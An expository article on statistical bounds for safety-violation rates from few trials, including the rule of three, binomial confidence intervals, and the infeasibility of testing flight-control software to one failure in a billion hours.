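# Measuring how often autonomous systems cross safety thresholds when only a few trials are available

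## How violation and prevention rates are defined, and what a few trials can establish

Engineers, regulators and AI developers often judge an autonomous system by its violation rate, which is the number of times it crosses a safety threshold divided by the amount of testing or use. A safety threshold is a stated limit that the system must not cross, such as a minimum distance from people, a minimum glucose level or a minimum selling price. Many of these systems also have a safeguard, such as an automatic brake or a program that checks each action before it runs. Their makers then quote a prevention rate, the share of would-be violations that the safeguard stops.

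Violation and prevention rates are both simple fractions, but they are hard to estimate from a few trials. Trials take time and money and sometimes put people at risk, so a developer may have only 10 or 50, and a rare violation will usually not appear in so few. A system that crosses its limit in one run out of twenty, on average, has about a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a violation.

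### Three prevention rates from one test

An invented hospital cart carries linen through the corridors by itself. Its safety threshold is 50 centimetres, and it must never come closer than that to a person while moving. Its guard is a brake with its own sensor. The maker runs 20 half-hour trials. A hazard arises in 8 of them, meaning that somebody steps into the cart's path. In 1 of those 8, the brake acts too late and the cart passes too close, which is a violation. The maker then disconnects the brake, replaces the people with padded dummies and runs 20 more trials, of which 6 end in a violation.

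How much does the brake prevent? The maker can truthfully print any of these:

- 95%, because 19 of the 20 guarded trials ended without a violation.
- 87.5%, because the cart came through 7 of its 8 hazards.
- 83%, because violations fell from 6 in 20 to 1 in 20, and (6 − 1)/6 is 0.83.

The 95% prevention rate counts the 12 trials in which nobody stepped out as successes for the brake. The same calculation gives a 70% prevention rate (14 of 20 trials without a violation) when the cart's brake is disconnected and can't prevent anything.

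The 87.5% figure excludes trials without hazards, but it assumes that every hazard would have become a violation without the brake. The unguarded runs suggest that some would not have. If hazards arose about as often in those runs, in 8 trials of 20, then the cart's ordinary steering dealt with 2 of them, and the brake probably prevented about 5 violations rather than the 7 implied by the 87.5%.

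Of the three figures, 83% comes closest to a share of would-be violations, because it estimates those violations from runs in which nothing stopped them, but it is also the most open to error. It rests on two small samples, and 6 violations in 20 trials are compatible with a long-run unguarded rate from 12% to 54% (a two-sided 95% interval, explained below). It also assumes that both sets of trials presented the same hazards, which may not hold because a padded dummy does not jump back as a person might. A prevention rate therefore means little without an explanation of how the would-be violations were identified.

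### Trials, opportunities and hours

The violation rate is similarly ambiguous because it can have different denominators. One violation in 20 trials is 5% per trial. One violation in 8 hazards is 12.5% per opportunity, where an opportunity is an occasion on which a violation could have happened. The 20 half-hour runs add up to 10 hours, so the cart's rate is also 0.1 violations per hour. Hours, miles and person-years all measure exposure, the amount of operation observed.

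For a safeguard that sits idle until needed, safety engineers call the rate per opportunity the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when needed. The cart's brake failed once in 8 demands, which gives an estimate of 12.5%.

No single denominator suits every purpose. A rate per trial depends on how long a trial lasts, and the same cart in hour-long runs would show nearly 10% per trial. A rate per hour falls if the cart spends more time standing still. A rate per opportunity depends on how a hazard is defined, and a loose definition, such as anyone within five metres, adds harmless opportunities and lowers the rate. The choice also depends on how the rate will be used. At 5% per run, a cart that makes 16 runs in an eight-hour shift has a 56% chance of at least one violation in the shift, if the runs are independent. The numerator depends on a convention too, since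 a cart that brushes past two people in one run could be counted as committing one violation or two. Tests of robot arms illustrate this problem.

A violation rate can also fail to reflect severity. Suppose a rival cart has 4 violations in 20 trials, each a pass at 45 centimetres, while the first cart's single violation was a collision that broke a patient's hip. The first cart's violation rate is still a quarter of the rival's. The same problem is broader for software agents (programs built on language models that act through other software). *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of such agents, describes actions that range from read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments. Counting each mistake once gives a wasted query the same weight as a wrong payment.

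To distinguish harms by severity, testers usually set a separate threshold for each grade of harm and count the events separately, for example passes under 50 centimetres, contacts and injuries. The most serious category is nearly always the one with no events, so separating harms more finely makes it more likely that the most important count will be zero.

### From the test to the long-run rate

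The true, or long-run, violation rate, usually written $p$, is the fraction of runs that would end in violation if the trials went on indefinitely under the same conditions. "The cart violates its limit in 5% of runs" is a claim about $p$, whereas "one violation in 20 trials" only describes what happened in a particular corridor during a particular fortnight. A test with $k$ violations in $n$ trials gives an estimate of $p$, written $\hat{p} = k/n$, which can be far from the true rate when $n$ is 20.

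*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tests learned planning policies against a violation limit of 5% and reports separately whether each policy's estimate and upper bound are within it. The upper bound is the highest true violation rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence. (Upper bounds here are one-sided and at 95% confidence unless another level is given.) The cart with 1 violation in 20 trials would pass on its estimate, which is exactly 5%, but fail by a wide margin on its upper bound, which is 21.6%.

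### The bound from a clean record

If the maker then fits a better brake and runs 20 new trials without a violation, the estimated violation rate is 0/20, or zero. Few people would believe the true rate is zero, but the trials are still evidence against high rates, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is with one line of algebra.

If the true violation rate is $p$, a single trial is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent trials are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a small $p$ this is close to 1. As $p$ grows it falls, and at some point a clean record becomes so improbable that one would rather give up the value of $p$ than believe in the luck. Convention puts that point at 5%:

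$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a cart stays within its limit in all $n = 20$ runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 13.9%. A cart that violated its limit in 13.9% of runs would produce 20 clean runs one time in twenty, and at any higher rate, it would do so less often.

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This well-known shortcut is called the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where drug makers need an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evaluating drug risks, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it.

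| Trials, all without violation | Upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The shortcut always errs on the high side, which is harmless here, and the error hardly matters from about 30 trials on. It also works for subgroups, but their smaller numbers of trials leave higher rates possible. If 5 of the cart's 20 clean runs were at night, the first row applies to night running, and a true rate of 45% remains possible.

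The same argument applies to hours of exposure, with a different formula. If violations occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives $\lambda = 3.00/T$. Ten hours without a violation are therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.3 per hour. To support a claim of less than one violation per thousand hours, the maker needs 3,000 hours without any. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, also from drug safety, gives a rule of thumb for choosing the formula, which is to use a binomial calculation if the denominator is a number of patients and a Poisson calculation if it is patient-years. By the same rule, a rate per trial needs the binomial calculation and a rate per hour needs the Poisson.

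Most makers have a limit to meet and want to know how many trials to run. Solving the same equation for $n$ gives $n \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, rounded up. The last column below applies if one violation occurs and uses the Clopper-Pearson method, described in the next part.

| Violation rate to support | Trials needed with no violation | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
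| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing that a violation rate is below a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials, and a single violation raises the number needed by more than half. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies that a program has learned by trial and error, gives about 45 failure-free episodes as sufficient for a 5% limit, and *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the same number. Both use 90% confidence, which accepts a 10% chance of passing a system whose violation rate is at the limit. Reducing that chance to 5% raises the requirement to 59 trials. In the second paper's table of bounds, also at 90% confidence, one unsafe result in 50 trials raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 4.5% to 7.6%.

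These numbers of trials are minimums that apply only when no violations occur, and even a good system sometimes has one. A cart with a true rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a violation. At a true rate of 3%, the chance is 17%. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* notes that a policy with a true rate of 3–4% will usually fail to obtain the bound that the paper's criterion requires, which leaves the test inconclusive. To show that a system is over its limit, a tester needs a lower bound above the limit. For 1 violation in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound is only 0.3%, so the first version of the cart, with its 5% estimate, could still be very safe or very unsafe.

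### Carrying a clean record over to real use

The 13.9% applies to one run. A cart with that true rate would have a 91% chance of at least one violation over the 16 runs of a shift, so 20 clean trials do not rule out violations in about nine of every ten shifts.

The conversion is less obvious for tasks with several steps. To test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous project, such as acquiring resources for itself, developers often divide the project into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and let it try a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what follows when all these attempts fail. In its example, the agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole project.

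Forty failures with no successes are consistent with a success probability of up to about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 0.00006. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four consecutive successes, and a run of four can start at $B-3$ places among $B$ attempts. The chance of completion is therefore at most $(B-3) \times 0.00006$, which stays within 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted version of the bound extends this to 185. But if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, and the chance stays within 1% only up to 10 attempts. The limit therefore depends on how much progress a failure erases in deployment, which can't be determined from the number of failures.

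Adding the bounds for separate components also gives too pessimistic a total. Suppose the cart has a lift mechanism with its own 20 clean trials and its own bound of 13.9%. The two bounds add up to 27.8% for a failure of either, but if both failure rates were as high as their bounds, the chance of both components passing all their trials would be 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding of pessimism among the main shortcomings of the rule of three. It also notes that the rule loses its simplicity once an event has been observed. Someone comparing an option with no events to one with a few is then apt to use a different method for each.

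### Intervals for one violation, or a few

Three methods cover the general case. Statisticians usually present them as two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side. A safety claim mostly needs only the upper limit, with the whole 5% above it. It helps to check which one a report uses, because for 0 violations in 20 trials the two-sided upper limit is 16.8% and the one-sided limit is 13.9%.

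The Clopper-Pearson method extends the clean-record argument. Having seen $k$ violations, one looks for the true rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 1 violation in 20 trials that means adding the probability of none to the probability of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^{20} + 20\,p\,(1-p)^{19} = 0.05,$$

which a computer solves as $p = 21.6\%$. With $k = 0$ the second term drops out and the zero-event bound comes back. Applied to the brake alone, with its 1 failure in 8 demands, the method gives 47%. The brake that "survived 87.5% of hazards" may in the long run fail nearly every other time.

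The Wilson method approximates the exact binomial sum with a normal distribution. Its upper bound is the largest rate $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed fraction, where the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is calculated from $p$ rather than from the observed fraction. When the observed fraction is zero, the bound satisfies $p^2 = z^2 p(1-p)/n$, which gives $p = z^2/(n+z^2)$. With $z = 1.645$, the one-sided 95% value, and $n = 20$, the bound is 11.9%.

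Bayesian intervals start from a prior, a probability distribution over $p$ that represents beliefs before the test. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, and the upper bound is the value with 95% of the posterior probability below it. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $k$ violations in $n$ trials, its posterior is the beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. With no violations, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, as if there had been one more clean trial. A popular alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds one half instead of one to each count and gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

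| Method | 0 of 20: upper bound | 1 of 20: upper bound | 0 of 20: two-sided 95% | 1 of 20: two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 13.9% | 21.6% | 0 to 16.8% | 0.1 to 24.9% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 19.6% | 0 to 16.1% | 0.9 to 23.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 13.3% | 20.7% | 0.1 to 16.1% | 1.2 to 23.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 9.0% | 18.0% | 0 to 11.7% | 0.5 to 21.1% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 13.0% | 0 to 0 | −4.6 to 14.6% |

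Leaving aside the last row for a moment, the methods differ most when there are no violations, and more trials do not cure this. For 0 of 300 the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.99% and the Jeffreys bound 0.64%, about the same ratio as for 0 of 20. More violations do cure it. At 20 of 400, Clopper-Pearson gives 7.2% and Wilson 7.1%, and nobody need care which one the tester used. With a clean record the prior still carries weight however neutral it looks, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different noninformative priors can then give conflicting advice. (Their own preference is for priors that contain real information, an approach that returns with self-driving cars.)

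*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), the standard comparison of confidence intervals for a proportion, recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. It calls the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the tester insists on strict coverage. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval often contains it in well over 95% of experiments, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

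Jeffreys and Wilson intervals suit someone who wants good intervals on average over all possible rates. For a safety claim, the error that matters is an upper bound below the true rate. A cart with a true violation rate of 10% completes 20 trials without a violation 12% of the time, and in each of those cases the 95% Jeffreys upper bound of 9.0% is too low. That error rate is more than twice the nominal 5%. For a true rate of 12%, the Wilson bound is too low in 8% of such 20-trial tests. Of the three methods, only Clopper-Pearson keeps the frequency of this error at or below 5% whatever the true rate is. That seems worth a couple of percentage points of extra width when deciding whether to use a machine around patients.

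### Why the textbook formula fails at zero

The last row of the table comes from the formula in most introductory courses, known as the normal approximation or Wald interval:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}.$$

The 95% normal-approximation interval for the violation rate is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of $n$ runs with a violation. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. If all 20 runs are clean, $\hat{p}$ and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Any number of clean runs, even one, gives this same interval. With 1 violation in 20 runs, the interval has positive width but starts at −4.6%, which is an impossible rate.

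Specialised benchmarks for language models often have only tens of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for several models on a 20-question tool-use test. Some of the intervals have zero width, and others extend above 100%. The researchers also simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and regard Clopper-Pearson intervals as too wide.

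When the true rate is low, a larger sample does not always make the textbook interval more reliable. Brown and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.5%. As the number of trials grows, the interval's coverage rises gradually to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval for a test with exactly one event moves from just above 0.5% at 591 trials to just below it at 592. From then on, the interval excludes the true rate whenever a test has exactly one event, which happens in about 15% of tests with 592 trials.

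*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning under safety constraints, considers rules that certify a system as safe from its average cost plus a margin computed from the spread of the sample. It proves that any valid rule of this kind must keep a positive margin even when every observation is the same, because a system whose true average is over the threshold can still produce a sample with no spread. The proof uses the familiar quantity $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error and $n$ is the number of observations.

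### What "95% confidence" does not mean

The clean cart's bound of 13.9% comes from a procedure that, when used on many systems, gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the cart's true rate is below 13.9%, because the calculation assumes a true rate and works out how often the data would look like this. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as giving such a probability. A Bayesian credible interval does give one, but it requires a prior.

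The gap between the readings can be large. Suppose a hospital tests 100 models of cart for 20 runs each, and 90 models have a true violation rate of 0.1% while the other 10 have a true rate of 20%. On average, about 88 of the good models and 0.1 of the bad ones finish without a violation. Roughly one in 770 models with a clean record therefore has a true rate above 13.9%, the upper bound at 95% confidence for 20 runs without a violation. If a second hospital tests 10 good models and 90 bad ones, about 10 good models and 1 bad one finish without a violation, so nearly one in ten models with a clean record has a true rate above the bound. The bound is the same in both hospitals, but the prior evidence, meaning what was known about the carts' safety before the trials, is different.

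The upper bound of 13.9% is not an estimate of the rate. A cart with a true rate of 0.01% would also be expected to complete 20 clean runs, so that result gives no reason to think the rate is near 13.9%. The stated confidence level applies only if the maker planned the test in advance and would have reported any outcome. If a cart's true rate is 13.9%, a maker who runs five batches of 20 has a 23% chance of getting at least one clean batch to publish.

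### Four assumptions

Every bound so far depends on conditions that the arithmetic cannot check.

**The system stays fixed.** All the trials must share a single $p$. If the maker adjusts the brake software after run 12, only the 8 clean runs that follow count for the new cart, and its bound is 31%. Systems built on language models may not meet this assumption even when the maker adjusts nothing. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on validating such agents, describes behaviour that can drift with memory, updates and changing workflows. Only 14 of those papers dealt mainly with whether a result stays valid over time. Mixing different systems also breaks the assumption, so *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* computes no bound from draws pooled over training runs or scenarios.

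**The trials are independent.** Given the true rate, the result of one trial must not help predict the result of another. Suppose the cart's 20 runs consist of 4 repeats in each of 5 corridor layouts, and repeats in the same layout always have the same result. Then the maker has 5 trials and a bound of 45%. Real repeats are rarely so uniform, and the effective number of trials lies between 5 and 20. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage across sample sizes.

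Dependence between attempts can also cause errors after the test, when measured success rates are combined to predict the outcome of a campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues construct a case with a hidden condition that holds for either all of a campaign's attempts or none of them. Suppose it holds in 1% of campaigns, and the agent always succeeds when it holds and never otherwise. Tests from fresh starts then show a 1% success rate at each of two milestones. If the attempts were independent, the chance of passing both milestones in two attempts would be 0.01%, but it is actually 1%, a hundred times higher.

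**The conditions come from the operational profile**, which is the set of conditions the system meets in real use and how often it meets each. Suppose the cart violates its limit in 0.5% of runs through quiet corridors and 20% of runs through crowded ones. A test with 19 quiet runs and 1 crowded run has a 73% chance of showing no violations. On a ward where half of all runs are crowded, the same cart has a violation rate of just over 10%. For AI agents, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the transport assumption. It requires success rates measured from prepared states to be at least as high as those the agent has in deployment, whatever has happened before. Their audit does not test this assumption, and a longer audit of the same kind would not test it either.

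**The formulas assume that the test detects every violation.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who collect evidence on the harms of treatments, raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough were the detection methods, and how many patients did the researchers study, for how long? The formulas account for number and duration, but not for missed events. Drug-safety analysts who suspect under-reporting sometimes multiply the observed cases by as much as ten, as *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes. Multiplying a count of zero has no effect, so the correction has to be applied to the upper bound instead. If the cart's distance sensor registers only half of all close passes, 20 runs with no recorded violation are compatible with a true rate as high as 27.8%. If it registers one in ten, the same runs don't rule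 out any rate.

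## Flight-control software: a limit of one failure in a billion hours

Airliners must meet a far stricter limit than the 5% that the hospital cart's maker could support with 59 clean runs. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of no more than about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Since about 1990, engineers have argued over whether anyone can show, before an aircraft enters service, that its software meets such a limit.

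### Where the number comes from

According to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), British regulators derived the limit in the 1960s for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that systems on the new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the limit: $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the figure.

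The billion-hour figure therefore rests on two rough estimates and a round number, but it is not an extravagant demand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure. (This implies $10^8$ flight hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft.) If each aircraft had 100 such systems, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet over those 30 years would be ten.

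Hardware can meet the limit even if no single part lasts a billion hours. According to *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021), realistic hardware fails about once in $10^5$ hours, and designers reach $10^{-9}$ failures per hour by duplicating it. If two units fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$.

Regulators dropped the numerical limit for software. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) explained that its numerical methods did not apply directly to software, because nobody could assess how many errors remained after development and testing. Developers instead follow DO-178, an industry standard for specifying, writing and checking airborne software. Its current version has 71 objectives for the most critical level, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Littlewood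 and Strigini objected that if $10^{-9}$ comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

### How long a test would take

It may seem odd to give software a failure rate at all, since a program does not wear out and repeats its errors exactly when the same circumstances recur. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, answer that the randomness comes from outside. The aircraft and the weather supply an unpredictable stream of inputs, and some of those inputs trigger a fault. If each input has probability $p$ of doing so and the program handles $K$ inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

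$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt},$$

so $Kp$ acts as a constant failure rate per hour.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then calculated how long a test would have to run. Their example is a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours. If $n$ copies run at the same time, the first failure occurs after $10^{10}/n$ hours on average.

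| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{10}$ hours | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | $10^9$ hours | 114,155 |
| 100 | $10^8$ hours | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | $10^6$ hours | 114 |

Budgets for this kind of equipment rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also be weak evidence about the failure rate. Testers need to wait for three failures to distinguish this system from one that is ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of passing the bad one. Even with 10,000 copies, that takes 342 years.

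The rule of three requires $3 \times 10^9$ hours of testing without a failure to support a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour with 95% confidence. That would take 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, contains a table based on this arithmetic. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and for functions that run continuously, each level covers a tenfold range in the number of dangerous failures per hour.

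*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table, which uses the strict end of each band. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end and gets a tenth as many hours. Both sets of hours below are for 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, strict end (IEC 61508) | Clean hours, lenient end (Ladkin) |
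|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^6$ | $3 \times 10^5$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^7$ | $3 \times 10^6$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^8$ | $3 \times 10^7$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $3 \times 10^9$ | $3 \times 10^8$ |

The operating hours Ladkin gives are enough to place a function somewhere inside its band, but for SIL 4 they still come to about 34,000 years. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard's table lists 300,000 failure-free demands for SIL 4, which might be feasible in a simulator. The table is only advisory, and Ladkin notes that the standard sets numerical targets for whole safety functions, not for software alone.

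Software in wide use can collect that many hours, but they may not be valid evidence. Ladkin describes a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with about $10^8$ logged hours and no failure, three times what the lenient end of SIL 3 requires. The calculation is valid only if the logs are complete, the operational profile is unchanged, and the chance of failure does not depend on what the software has done since it started. But an operating system accumulates stored data from the moment it boots, and probably never receives the same sequence of inputs twice. Ladkin judges the claim close to impossible to establish.

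Daniels and Tudor give a simpler example. A program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.00009 failures per hour, but it fails the next day. They conclude that assuming a constant probability of failure is unwarranted for most software. Ladkin would keep the assumption for programs that return to a known state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do, and Daniels and Tudor allow a similar exception for a simple interlock with no memory. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many real programs satisfy the assumption than about the mathematics.

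### Repairing faults as they appear

Developers usually repair each fault that testing reveals and then continue testing. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. This gets more information from a test than a plain count of failures, because each repair should make the program more reliable than it has been so far.

Further testing improves reliability more slowly as the program gets better. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. At the 130th, after 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total test time had grown nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean had grown less than fourfold, so the ratio of test time to the mean had risen from 22 to about 70. Even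 if that ratio rose no further, reaching a mean of $10^9$ hours would take $7 \times 10^{10}$ hours of testing.

This happens because faults that many inputs trigger appear early and get repaired early, leaving those that almost no inputs trigger. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

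Butler and Finelli carried the calculation through to the end for a program from an earlier experiment. Its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 in the first version to 0.00077 in the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates falls by 1.415 per repair, so each repair divides the failure rate by about four. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the program handles only one input a minute. To fail less than once in $10^9$ hours, it must fail on fewer than $10^{-9}/60 = 1.67 \times 10^{-11}$ of its inputs.
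2. On the fitted line, the rate drops below that figure when the 17th bug is gone.
3. Just before that repair, the program fails on $4.55 \times 10^{-11}$ of its inputs, so the 17th bug takes on average $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ test inputs to appear.
4. At 1,000 times operating speed, or 0.06 seconds per input, that is 42 years of testing for one bug.

For five other programs from the same experiment, the estimated testing times were 19 to 66 years. Butler and Finelli regard 10,000 to 100,000 inputs an hour as more typical of real systems, and at those rates testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. All these estimates depend on the line staying straight over seven further powers of ten, which nobody could check without doing the testing.

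The models also usually treat every repair as successful. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse it could make the program. The only way they find to gain confidence in the last repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure.

### What a clean period predicts

How much, then, does a long run without failure tell us about the next one? Littlewood and Strigini answer with a Bayesian calculation that needs only a few lines. Let failures occur at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$. The probability of seeing none in $t_0$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. To represent an observer with no prior evidence, they give every rate from zero upwards the same weight, $p(\lambda) \propto 1$. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the data, and scaling the result so that it integrates to one, gives the posterior

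$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failure in } t_0) = t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}.$$

The probability of another $t$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$ averaged over this posterior:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is about 1%, which no airline would accept, and its chance of lasting $10^9$ hours is about one in a million. To have an even chance of lasting $10^9$ hours, it must first run for $10^9$ hours without failure.

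The result depends on a prior that gives equal weight to every failure rate from zero to infinity. These weights have an infinite total, so the prior is not a true probability distribution (statisticians call it improper), and it treats a thousand failures an hour as no less plausible than one in a thousand years. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more common way to express ignorance, with weight proportional to $1/\lambda$, gives no usable prediction when the test has no failures. The prior's pessimism matters less than one might expect, because the posterior's 95% upper bound is $3.00/t_0$, exactly the bound derived without a prior in the previous section.

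Someone with real prior evidence can do better, so they repeat the calculation with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of priors with two adjustable parameters, $a$ and $b$. The chance of another $t$ hours becomes

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of lasting $10^6$ hours, and the program completes a 1,000-hour test without a failure. A prior with $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$ meets this requirement after the test. But before the test ($t_0 = 0$), it already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting $10^6$ hours, so nearly all the confidence had to come from the prior rather than the test. With $a = 0.5$, the starting chance has to be 49.9%. The test raises the chance more if $b$ is very small. With $b = 1$, a starting chance of about 25% is enough, though that is still high for an untested program.

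### Three versions and a vote

Since duplication works for hardware, engineers tried it for software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. A bug in one version does no harm unless another version fails on the same input.

Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million. That is a level that testing can reach. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

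$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

At one input per second, the system's failure probability is $1.08 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. Modest tests of three programs seem to have established this rate, which no test of the whole system could establish.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can conclude from the three test results only that the hourly probability lies between 0, if the versions never fail together, and about $10^{-2}$, the chance that a single version fails.

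Littlewood and Strigini give a good reason to expect versions to fail together even when their programmers never meet. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the next version may fail on it too. Suppose that one input in a thousand is hard, and that each version fails on one hard input in a thousand and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in a million, but a given pair fails together on $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$ of inputs, a thousand times more often than independence implies.

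An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson confirmed the suspicion. Butler and Finelli report that the two researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so often that the researchers could reject independence at 99% confidence. Voting still improved reliability. A later analysis of the same data, cited by Daniels and Tudor, found that a majority of three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single one. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement at that failure rate would have been several hundredfold.

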